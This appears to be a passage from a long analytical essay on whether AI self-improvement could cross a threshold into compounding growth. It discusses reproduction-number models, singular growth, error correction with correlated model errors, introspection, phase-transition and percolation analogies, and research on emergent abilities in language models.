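He set the 24 years in the top row to match surveys in which experts put AGI at around 2050. He says that his values for a, β and k aren't based on direct empirical estimates and that he chose them to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the table isn't a forecast. It does show that crossing 1 need not be the event that matters most. With a at 0.5, gains never compound, but ASI arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. With a at 3, gains stop compounding long before AGI, but ASI arrives 71 years earlier than without feedback. Feedback below 1 still cancels much of the rise in difficulty, which saves a lot of time over a long stretch of progress.

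In every case where the number rises above 1, it eventually falls below 1 again because capability approaches a fixed limit. A new architecture or scientific discovery could raise that limit and increase the number again. Burtsev therefore allows for several bursts of compounding with slower periods in between.

The delay doesn't affect whether the reproduction number is above 1, but it limits how fast a lead can grow. However much effort a laboratory puts in, its lead can at most multiply by the reproduction number once per delay. Burtsev assumes a delay of half a year, so a lead would take about six years to double with a reproduction number of 1.06, and six months with a reproduction number of 2.

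### Loops that run through other laboratories and other technologies

Laboratories that would each stall alone can compound together only if improvements flow in both directions. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and every gain of 1 at the first leads to a gain of 0.9 at the second. If the second gives nothing back, gains fade in both, because the boost to the second never leads to further gains at the first. If the second gives back just 0.1 for every gain of 1, the combined reproduction number is 0.8 plus the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, which is 1.1, and gains compound across the pair.

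For any number of laboratories, Burtsev arranges these figures in a matrix and takes its largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which the whole network's gains multiply each round once their distribution among the laboratories has settled. He compares three made-up networks. In the first, three closed laboratories share little, and the leader has a number of exactly 1. In the second, three open laboratories are each below 1 but exchange a lot. In the third, rival blocs put in 50% more effort than the open laboratories but share less and take longer to absorb each other's advances. The rival blocs reach AGI first, after 9.0 years compared with 9.75 for the open laboratories, but the open laboratories reach ASI first, after 12.6 years compared with 13.4. Different made-up figures could reverse that order, but the comparison shows why spending alone is a poor guide to how close a field is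 to the loop threshold.

The same mathematics applies to technologies that improve one another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) use elasticities as the matrix entries. Cunningham and colleagues explain that each elasticity is the percentage by which one input accumulates faster when there is 1 per cent more of another. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue is above 1. Suppose we replace the two laboratories with software and chips, each with an elasticity of 0.8 for its effect on its own progress, and with elasticities of 0.9 and 0.1 for their effects on each other's. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, because the largest eigenvalue is 1.1.

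Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to algorithms, data and the computing power that goes into training, experiments and running AI researchers. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more data and computing power. On the assumption that these inputs grow one for one with output, the condition becomes a sum of three terms that has to exceed 1:

- the software loop described above;
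- a loop in which income buys training compute and data, which make models more capable directly;
- a loop in which income buys compute for research, which leads to better algorithms.

If the software loop contributes 0.7 and the other two loops contribute 0.2 each, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates, although the software loop alone would slow down. If the loop through training compute and data were strong enough, it could accelerate growth by itself, without new algorithms. So evidence that software improvement fades on fixed hardware would not settle whether improvement from the three loops together also fades.

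The wider loop is slower, though, because it includes raising money and building data centres. If growth accelerates only when the wider loop is included, these slow steps limit how fast it accelerates, just as delayed neutrons limited how fast the reaction grew in the Chicago pile. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main estimate partly for this reason.

Burtsev derived his condition independently but notes that it is closely related to Cunningham and colleagues'. The agreement is not very surprising, because both models compare how much each improvement helps later research with how much difficulty it adds, and both express this as a number that is above 1 when the help is greater. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the condition at one moment and leave open how it will change, while Burtsev assumes a definite path for it. Neither has shown that the number rises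 with capability in actual AI research.

### Why growth to infinity needs ever shorter rounds

In the economists' model, λ > β leads to singular growth, which passes every finite level by a finite date if the equation holds forever. Ord argues that this result depends on treating feedback as continuous. Actual loops work in rounds, because someone has to build the better system before it can help with the next one.

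If A starts at 2 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it becomes infinite after six months. If A² is instead added once a year, A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, but it is finite at every date. No rule for the size of the gains can change this, because only finitely many yearly rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

Singular growth therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

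1. The times of all the rounds, added up for ever, come to a finite total.
2. Capability grows without limit as the rounds go on.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on satisfy the first condition because they add up to two years. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because their sum is infinite. Growth is singular only if both conditions hold. It is never singular when the rounds shorten too slowly, however large the gains. If the rounds shorten fast enough, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are sufficient.

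Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster researchers need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on, until their speed becomes infinite after four years. Few people expect that to happen literally, because a chip factory takes time to build however quickly its designers think.

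Eth and Davidson see a way for rounds of software improvement to keep getting shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, developers could use a factor of 10 to train a bigger model and the remaining factor of 3 to finish sooner, then do the same in the next round. Ord accepts that rounds could get much shorter but expects every kind of loop to reach a minimum length. Some loops are already very short, such as rewriting the software around a fixed model, which can take seconds. But they cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Ord's view seems more plausible over the long run, and it still allows a lot of acceleration before loops reach that minimum.

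If the time per round has a minimum and each round multiplies capability by the same factor, Ord expects growth to speed up while the rounds get shorter, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off at some limit. The acceleration comes from the shorter rounds, so it doesn't require larger improvements per round.

A laboratory can in principle find out whether a loop's gains compound at present by comparing one round's gains with the next. But whether growth is singular depends on how the loop behaves at every higher level of capability, because faster growth at some levels can make up for slower growth at others. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless we already know the form of the equation. Suppose a measure of capability rose by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month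 after. A model like Jones's would suggest a date at which it becomes infinite. But if the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would be about 300 times as high after a year and would never become infinite.

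## Why might the loop depend on how capable the system already is?

In Burtsev's model, gains start to compound only because he assumes that more of AI's work survives testing and review as AI gets more capable. Without some such reason, the reproduction number would stay the same as capability rose, or fall as research got harder, and there would be no capability threshold. Four other reasons could also make the loop depend on capability. Some of them create a threshold, with decay below it and growth above it, while others only make each gain in capability worth more than the last.

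### The last human step

Suppose AI does a share s of the work in a research project 100 times faster than people could, and people do the rest at their usual pace. A project that used to take one year now takes (1−s) + s/100 years, so research runs

1 / ((1−s) + s/100)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this kind of formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research | Extra speed from automating one more percentage point |
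|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2% |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10% |
| 99% | 50 | 99% |
| 100% | 100 | – |

If AI works about 100 times as fast as people but does only half of the research, people's half takes up 99 per cent of the time, and making AI even faster would hardly help. Once AI does 99 per cent of the work, people spend about as long on the remaining 1 per cent as AI spends on everything else, so automating that remainder roughly doubles the speed of research.

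This curve is steep but smooth, and it can still push the reproduction number above 1. Suppose each improvement automates one more percentage point of the work and makes the next improvement 5 per cent harder to find. Until AI does about 80 per cent of the work, difficulty rises faster than speed and the gains fade. After that, speed rises faster and the gains compound. If each improvement made the next one 10 per cent harder to find, the crossing point would be about 90 per cent. This example therefore has a capability threshold, but its position depends on how quickly research gets harder, and nothing abrupt happens when AI reaches it.

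The boost also ends at 100 per cent, because no human work is left to automate. After that, gains keep compounding only if AI labour grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Automating the last steps could produce a burst of progress that soon fades. It could also produce a sharp takeoff, if a single new system raised the automated share from 90 to 100 per cent and made research 11 times as fast overnight. In that case, the break in the trend would come from the sudden rise in the share, which the formula doesn't explain.

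The formula assumes that the human steps stay in place until AI can do them. But a laboratory with very fast AI and slow human reviewers would look for ways to need fewer reviews, so some of the speedup would come earlier and the final rise would be less steep.

A similar curve relates a model's accuracy to the length of the tasks it can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model gets each step right with the same probability and that one mistake ruins the task. The model then has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps if its accuracy per step is 90 per cent, 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can finish, whether it starts from 80 per cent accuracy or 99, so the 80 per cent mark, beyond which the paper describes sharp growth, is only where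 the curve starts to look steep on its chart.

### Errors that shrink or spread

The loop works differently if a system can correct its mistakes. But its checks can also be wrong, so checking may add more errors than it removes.

Each step of a piece of reasoning could be replaced with five steps, arranged so that the result is still correct if any one of them goes wrong, but not if two do. If each step goes wrong independently with probability q, ten pairs of steps could fail together, so the chance of a bad result is roughly 10q². Each further round of checking applies the same formula to the error rate from the round before. Over three rounds, an error rate of 0.05 falls to 0.025, 0.006 and 0.0004, while an error rate of 0.12 rises to 0.14, 0.21 and 0.43.

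This is a true threshold, at an error rate of 0.1, where 10q² equals q. (The formula slightly overstates the risk, and an exact calculation for five steps puts the threshold at about 0.13.) Two systems with error rates of 0.099 and 0.101 would seem equally good on any ordinary test. But by the formula, after ten rounds of checking, the first would make about three errors in a million, while the second would be useless. Each round, though, multiplies the work by five.

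The idea goes back to von Neumann, who lectured in 1952 on building reliable machines from unreliable parts and published the lectures in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*. He ran three copies of a network and fed their outputs into a component that returned the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3η² − 2η³, so for small error rates the coefficient in his scheme is 3, not 10. The majority component also fails, with probability ε. If ε is below 1/6, repeating the procedure holds the error at a stable level a little above ε. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts towards one half, which is no better than a coin toss.

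With parts that fail 8 per cent of the time, this arrangement still gives a wrong output about 10 per cent of the time, because nothing checks the final component. Von Neumann solved this by sending each signal along a bundle of lines and taking the value that nearly all the lines carried. With good enough parts, wider bundles could make the chance of failure as small as he liked. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) cites a later result with the same limit of 1/6, which shows that formulas built from three-input components can compute reliably at any error rate below it.

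All this depends on the errors being independent. Von Neumann assumed they were, but admitted that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another. For copies that may fail together, he gave only a looser upper limit on the chance of a wrong output, ε + 3η, which is always more than η, so every stage may add to the error. His design included a device to shuffle the lines in each bundle so that signals with a common source would not meet at the same majority component.

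AI models have nothing like this shuffling device, and their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong agreed on a wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

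Adding more voters can't solve this problem. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. They estimated how strongly a hidden common factor drives the votes, on a scale from 0 (the votes are independent) to 1 (the factor fully determines the votes). Models from different families scored about 0.6. By their formula, if every model is right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority of infinitely many models is still wrong about 14 per cent of the time. When they asked one model the same question repeatedly, the typical correlation was close to 1 and voting barely improved accuracy.

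Using models from different companies may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. This is a problem for the threshold argument, because progress that lowers the error rate may also make the remaining errors harder to catch.

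Shared errors may not remove the threshold, but they limit how much a system can improve once it is past it. Suppose a system's error rate is 0.05, of which 0.01 comes from misconceptions that every check shares. The rules above apply only to the other 0.04, so the total falls to 0.026, then 0.013, then 0.010, and stays there. At one uncaught error per hundred steps, the system will probably fail at any task of more than 69 steps that doesn't tolerate mistakes, however much checking it does.

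The best case for error correction comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Their system, MAKER, solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that requires over a million moves of disks between pegs, and it made no errors. For every move, it asked a language model repeatedly until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of all the others. It also threw out responses with warning signs such as faulty formatting, which often occur alongside errors that voting would miss.

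This method has a threshold too. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, requiring a larger lead makes the method more accurate when the model is right more than half the time, and less accurate when it is right less than half the time. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, a lead of three votes picks the right answer 99.86 per cent of the time, and a lead of six is wrong only about twice in a million. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, a lead of three picks the right answer 23 per cent of the time, and a lead of six 8 per cent.

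Li and Hai found almost no gain from asking one model repeatedly, but it worked well on this puzzle because each move is so simple that the right one is the model's most likely answer. The model's mistakes are occasional slips, which voting removes. Voting can't help with a question on which the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. Meyerson and colleagues also took the division into small steps as given, whereas working out the steps is a large part of the job in research.

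Errors can also depend on earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later turns. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not. So at least one kind of dependence between errors can disappear as AI improves.

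Research also offers checks that are independent of the model's judgment. If a model wrongly predicts that a change will make training more efficient, running the training will usually reveal the error. *Odds Law* (2026) proposes a version of von Neumann's theorem for problem-solving in which the quality of the checker replaces the reliability of the parts. That quality depends on how much more often the checker accepts a right answer than a wrong one. An experiment can be an excellent checker by this standard, but it may take weeks and it tests only what someone thought to measure.

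A system past the error threshold could turn extra computing power into longer stretches of reliable work. This might suddenly raise the reproduction number, though not necessarily above 1. Reliability lets a system carry out long plans made of steps it can already do, but the loop also needs new ideas.

### Learning without help

People still decide most of what AI systems learn from. Some participants in online discussions of takeoff argue that things would change once a system could make these decisions itself, because the world has a "culture overhang". An overhang is a stock of unused resources that a new system can exploit at once. Here it is everything people have written about how to think and work well, which is mixed in with a much larger amount of useless material. A system that could pick out the useful part would learn better ways of thinking, which would help it choose and understand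 what it reads next. It could improve this way without rewriting its own code.

Whether there is a threshold here depends on what the useless material does to the system that reads it. Suppose that out of every 100 claims, 20 are useful and 80 are misleading, and that each useful claim a system accepts improves its judgement by one unit while each misleading one sets it back by one. The system accepts 16 of the useful claims. If it also accepts 15 per cent of the misleading ones, or 12, it gains four units. If it accepts 25 per cent, or 20, it loses four. It would break even at 20 per cent. The better its judgement, the fewer misleading claims it accepts next time, so systems on either side of 20 per cent move further apart as they read, which makes that rate a true threshold.

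Suppose instead that the misleading claims only waste the system's time. Both systems gain 16 units from every 100 claims, but the one with worse judgement spends longer on the rest. It falls behind but keeps improving, so there is no threshold. Real libraries contain both claims that do harm and claims that only waste time, so the argument for a threshold needs evidence that bad material does enough harm to outweigh the benefit of the good material.

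One argument for a jump is a thought experiment in which many copies of a 12-year-old's mind get the whole internet and a thousand years to study it. They would probably produce little of value to the rest of the world. Copies of the same person at 19 might also fail, but they would have some chance of producing a great deal. Perhaps at some age in between, the copies become mature enough to divide up the work sensibly and reconsider their approach when it isn't working. The person who proposed the experiment accepts that the change might be gradual, and the experiment alone probably can't settle whether it is gradual or sudden.

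The same discussion compares two schoolchildren, one slightly more curious and productive than the other. At about ten they score 100 and 98 per cent on tests, but by the end of university the first can match or beat the second even in the second's speciality. Steady improvement at different rates could produce this gap without a threshold. If one person improves by 20 per cent a year and another by 10 per cent, after 20 years the first is 38 times as good as at the start and the second about 7 times. The comparison supports a threshold only if the weaker pupil stops improving altogether, for example by losing the motivation to work through difficult ideas.

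The overhang is also finite. A system could improve very quickly for a while by reading the best of what people know, but it would then have to make its own discoveries, as Lenat and Feigenbaum expected of Cyc. The ability to learn from existing knowledge might therefore set off a sharp rise without keeping the loop above 1 once the system had learned what was there.

### Knowing one's own design

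Zhang and colleagues conjecture that fully autonomous self-improvement requires introspection. To introspect in this way, a system needs a description of how it works and where it goes wrong that it can use to predict what a change to its own design would do.

Their formal argument starts from a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. Take any procedure f that always finishes and that turns the text of one program into the text of another. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that there is some program e that behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f makes out of e's own text. For example:

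- If f turns each program into one that prints the original's text, then e prints its own text.
- If f turns each program into one that simulates the original for up to a million steps, then e simulates itself for up to a million steps.

Zhang and colleagues add one component that scores the simulation and another that edits the text in response. The resulting program runs a model of itself, scores the model's performance and writes a modified successor that can do the same.

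Kleene's theorem shows that such programs exist. It doesn't show that any language model is one, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, or that the edits are good. They prove that no procedure can decide for every possible edit whether it would be an improvement, so their program has to rely on tests of limited length. They also prove that a program of this kind can turn itself into any other program, but in the proof it does so by accepting every change and trying all possible texts in order until it reaches the right one, which takes no intelligence. A short program can contain a complete description of itself and a brilliant system can lack one, so having one doesn't indicate how intelligent a system is.

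They also argue that self-description is necessary. A system that can edit any part of itself however it chooses, leaving the rest unchanged, can also make an edit that changes nothing, which means writing out its own text in full. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself alongside anything else. The system must therefore store a description of its working parts and a mechanism that rebuilds the whole from it, as von Neumann's self-reproducing machine did with its tape. The proof assumes that the system works out its edits for itself and that nobody gives it its own code.

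In an AI laboratory, the second assumption can easily fail. A model's code and its weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in files that a laboratory can let an AI agent access. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system with this access wouldn't need the built-in structure, but they don't count its self-improvement as autonomous. That is a reasonable use of the word, but whether the system rebuilds its code from an internal description or reads it from a file hardly affects whether gains compound.

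Human researchers have made AI far more capable without a working description of their own brains, and often without being able to predict what a change to a large neural network will do. They read the training code, try a change and measure the result. An AI system with the same skills could build its successor in the same way. The researchers' success is strong evidence that recursive self-improvement in the broad sense doesn't require introspection. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns a self-contained system that can edit every part of itself, and the researchers are separate from the AI they improve.

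The laboratory as a whole does have a description of its AI, in its code and records, and a defender of the conjecture could point to this. But laboratories have had such records for as long as they have built AI, so having them can't mark a new level of capability.

Self-knowledge could still make the loop stronger. If a system predicted its own behavior well enough that one in 20 of the changes it tried succeeded instead of one in 100, it would need only a fifth as many experiments for each success. The reproduction number would rise as the predictions became more accurate, with no special level of accuracy required. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the change would be sharp or gradual. They describe today's language models as having "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge.

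A sharper threshold could appear if a system had to decide which changes to accept using only its own judgement. The changes it accepted would do more good than harm only if its judgement were good enough, and harmful ones could damage the judgement it used in the next round. An outside test that rejects bad changes weakens this effect, because poor judgement then mostly wastes time and computing power. So the case for an introspection threshold is strongest for improvements that nobody can measure from outside, and much weaker for those that a test can detect.

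## How well does the comparison with phase transitions hold?

People who expect a threshold in self-improvement often compare it to water freezing or to a reactor going critical. In a phase transition, the collective state of many parts changes abruptly while a condition such as temperature varies smoothly. The comparison is attractive because it explains how steady progress could have an abrupt result. But people use "phase transition" for several kinds of change, which differ in how much warning to expect and whether anyone could reverse them.

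### Freezing, magnets, chain reactions and tipping points

Freezing is a first-order transition, which means that properties such as density jump. Very clean water can stay liquid far below 0 °C, because a tiny ice crystal melts again unless it grows past a certain size. This supercooled state is metastable, meaning that it lasts until a large enough disturbance ends it. Supercooled water looks like any other water, so there is little warning before it freezes. Once a large enough crystal forms, the rest freezes quickly. Ice that formed at −15 °C doesn't melt until it reaches 0 °C, and this dependence on history is called hysteresis.

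A takeoff would resemble freezing if a large overhang had built up and a single missing ingredient were enough to release it. Removing the ingredient later wouldn't undo the change, because the stronger systems would already exist. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses similar terms to describe how language models learn to reason. In this theory, a model's reasoning is a random walk through a network of internal states. Training that rewards correct final answers merges compatible paths and makes incompatible ones compete, and the network goes through nucleation, growth and freezing. The theory covers one model's training, so it doesn't show that a series of models improving one another would behave the same way.

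A heated iron magnet goes through a continuous transition, in which its magnetism weakens without a jump and reaches zero at about 770 °C. When the iron cools, magnetic order returns at the same temperature. Random fluctuations get larger and last longer as the iron approaches that temperature, which gives warning of the transition.

A chain reaction reaches its critical point when each event triggers an average of one other. As the average rises toward 1, chains last longer before they die out, which is a warning sign. Most chains still die out when the average is just above 1. If the average falls below 1 again, growth stops, as it did in Fermi's pile whenever the operators pushed the control rods back in.

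The loop threshold is a critical point of this kind. In Burtsev's equations, the rate at which a laboratory's lead grows or shrinks passes smoothly through zero at the threshold. If rising difficulty alone would shrink a lead by about 10 per cent a year, and improvements take half a year to feed back into research, the lead shrinks by about half a per cent a year at a reproduction number of 0.95 and grows by about half a per cent a year at 1.05. Chance leads take longer to fade as the threshold approaches, but this warning sign would be hard to detect among a few laboratories that all keep changing their methods. Crossing back is easy in this model and happens on its own once research gets hard enough, though the laboratory keeps the capability it has gained.

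A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting levels as some condition varies. Suppose a system's skill, x, fades at a rate of x per year because its knowledge goes out of date. People add h per year, and the system adds x²/4 through its own work, so skill changes at a rate of

h − x + x²/4

If h is 0.75, skill settles at 1. A disturbance that raises it to 2.9 fades, but one that raises it past 3 sets off runaway growth. As people contribute more, raising h, the resting level rises and the tipping point falls until they meet at 2 when h is 1. If h goes any higher, skill has no resting level and grows without limit.

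Small disturbances fade more slowly as this system approaches its tipping point, which provides a warning. A disturbance takes 1.4 years to halve when h is 0.75 and 6.9 years when h is 0.99. But tipping can be hard to reverse. If skill has passed 3, cutting h back to 0.75 won't stop the growth, and once skill passes 4, growth continues even if people contribute nothing.

The example assumes that skill fades when nobody maintains it. This assumption fits AI capability in general poorly, because a laboratory can store a model and use it unchanged years later. It fits better when a system keeps learning from unreliable material without outside checks.

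So calling the threshold "critical" is a weak argument for a sharp takeoff. A sharp takeoff would need something like an overhang that a new system releases all at once, a tipping point, or a reproduction number that jumps well past 1 within a round or two. A gradual rise past 1 isn't enough.

### A network that suddenly holds together

Percolation is the continuous transition that researchers most often apply to learning. One example is a network with a large number of nodes, where pairs are linked at random so that each node has c links on average. The nodes form many tiny clusters when c is small, and most of them belong to a single giant cluster when c is large.

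Let S be the share of nodes in the giant cluster. A node is outside it only if none of the node's links lead into it, which has a probability of e^(−cS) when the links are random. So

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

The equation always has the solution S = 0, and a second solution appears when c passes 1.

| Average links per node (c) | Share in the giant cluster (S) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
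| 2.0 | 0.80 |

In a network of a million nodes, raising the average number of links per node from 0.9 to 1.1 means adding 100,000 links to the existing 450,000. The largest cluster then grows from a few thousand nodes at most to about 176,000. No single link accounts for this growth. S, the fraction of nodes in the largest cluster, rises continuously from zero, but steeply.

The same mathematics describes a chain reaction. If we follow links outward from a node, each new node leads to c others on average, and S is the probability that we never run out of new nodes. So if each event in a chain reaction triggers 1.1 others on average (c = 1.1), a chain that starts from a single event has an 18 per cent chance of continuing for ever.

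The transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large network. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) illustrates the transition with 100 simulations of 1,000-node networks. In networks of that size, the largest cluster typically contains about a hundred nodes when c is exactly 1, so the transition is blurred. If a research loop has only a few dozen important parts, its transition should be even more blurred.

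In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model's abilities appear in this way. They trained a model on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as a man or a telephone, and 18,000 properties, divided into ten separate classes. The language has a grammar and restricts which words go together, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. The model had to write valid sentences, put scrambled sentences in order, and build sentences from given words.

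The model learned in stages:

- After about 100 training steps, it wrote grammatical sentences.
- After about 1,000 steps, its score for matching subjects, verbs and objects rose from almost zero to perfect.
- After about 10,000 steps, it began to work out which descriptions suit which entities, including pairs that it had never seen together.

Lubana and colleagues can tell that the model did more than memorise in the last stage, because the training text included only about 15 per cent of the valid pairs of entities and descriptions, and the model's score stayed near that figure before rising to 30 or 35 per cent. Scores on unscrambling and sentence building also improved shortly after the second and third stages, because both tasks depend on the same knowledge.

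The percolation model covers only the last stage. It treats entities and properties as nodes, and links an entity to a property when the trained model has learned that pair. If the trained model has learned that a man can walk, that a man can be stoic and that a lawyer can walk, a path runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", and the trained model can infer that a lawyer can be stoic. When there are few links, most nodes have no path between them. A giant cluster of connected nodes forms when the number of links reaches about the square root of the number of possible pairs. One class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, so the cluster forms at about 400 links.

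This gives a testable prediction that the last stage should take twice as much training to begin if the language has four times as many properties. The results fit this well for the last stage, but not for unscrambling sentences with descriptions, where four times as many properties meant eight times as much training. Lubana and colleagues don't have an explanation, and the relationship changed again when they doubled the number of entities. So they predicted when the model would learn one structure, but not when it would learn a skill that builds on it.

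Later work has found similar patterns without settling whether percolation causes them. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), a model traced paths through a network using only the examples in its prompt. Its accuracy jumped once the prompt was long enough, and the length it needed grew as a fixed power of the number of nodes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalises the percolation idea by treating learned regularities as nodes and linking those that can work together. It also describes a simplified model that memorises its training tasks unless they are varied enough, in which case it learns to handle new ones, so a threshold can arise without percolation.

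Percolation makes it plausible that steadily accumulating knowledge could suddenly become much more useful. But the model in these experiments learned from text that people supplied, and its new abilities didn't help to train a successor. To support the claim that self-improvement has a capability threshold, someone would also have to show that a connected body of skills raises the reproduction number from below 1 to above 1.

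### Do language models really acquire abilities suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). Typically, models up to a certain size did no better than chance on a task, and larger ones did much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples of emergent abilities.

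Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence describes the shape of a curve and doesn't identify what changes inside the model. *Emergence* therefore seems too generous in crediting them with making the comparison with phase transitions "concrete and rigorous". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Wei and colleagues left the underlying mechanism open.

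Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an artifact of how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. If the model gets each step right half the time, its average score is 0.001. At 0.8 per step it scores 0.11, at 0.9 it scores 0.35, and at 0.95 it scores 0.60. On a graph, the ability seems absent for a long time and then seems to appear, although accuracy per step has improved steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to smoother scores, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer, many of the jumps disappeared.

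The jump still matters. If an answer with nine of its ten steps correct is worthless, the system does become useful quite suddenly. But someone who had tracked accuracy per step could have seen the change coming.

Smoother scores can also be misleading. One score that Schaeffer and colleagues used measures how far each digit of an answer is from the correct digit. Lubana and colleagues point out that it rates 22 and 11 as equally good answers to 10 + 11, although 22 is much closer to 21. A smooth curve on such a score may not show progress towards learning to add.

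*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions another explanation that needs no phase transition. Larger models get predictably better at using examples in their prompts and at following instructions, and these two improvements may explain many of the abilities that seemed to appear suddenly.

More recent experiments show that some jumps remain even on smooth scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of small models from different random starting points. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well and others failing almost completely. The probability of success rose gradually with model size. But a researcher who trains one model of each size, as most do, would probably see a run of failures followed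 by a run of successes, and might conclude that the ability appears at a particular size.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. They found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last layers and retraining it from 80 random starting points. When multiple-choice questions made up 5 per cent of the new training data, almost every copy scored near zero. At 10 per cent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all of them scored about as well as guessing or better. But most of this difference comes from learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a modest ability.

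There was also a minimum size for learning the longer sums. Models with fewer than three layers, or with only one of the components called attention heads in each layer, never managed them. Some models just above that minimum succeeded, but a typical model seemed to acquire the skill only at a considerably larger size.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of language models saved repeatedly during training, in five sizes with ten random starting points each. When the task was to continue a number sequence that had begun to repeat, the probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. All ten versions of each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did.

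The leap came when attention heads, which determine how much weight a model gives to each earlier word, learned which words to weight. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the leap into the version of the model from just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. In a separate artificial task, they nudged a model's attention towards the right places from the start, and it learned smoothly and almost instantly. The suddenness therefore seems to come from the difficulty of finding the right attention pattern rather than from the ability itself, so a different design or a hint could remove it.

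In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found gradual change behind another sudden improvement. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly learns to handle new ones. The researchers analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers in a cycle, as on a clock face, and measured separately how much it relied on memorised answers and how well its general method worked. The general method had developed gradually, long before test results improved, and the abrupt improvement came when the network got rid of what it had memorised.

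In grokking, the improvement on new examples is real, but someone with the right measure of the network's internals could have predicted it. Lubana and colleagues caution that the explanation may not apply to large language models. Grokking happens when a network sees the same examples repeatedly, while language models see most of their training text only about once.

Conversely, a smooth average can hide sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits a model's average error into the errors on individual examples and finds many abrupt improvements that don't show in the average. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that overall error fell gradually while performance on particular kinds of phrases went through clear transitions. If a model acquires 1,000 skills, each in an instant but at different times, its average score rises in steps of 0.1 percentage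 points and looks smooth.

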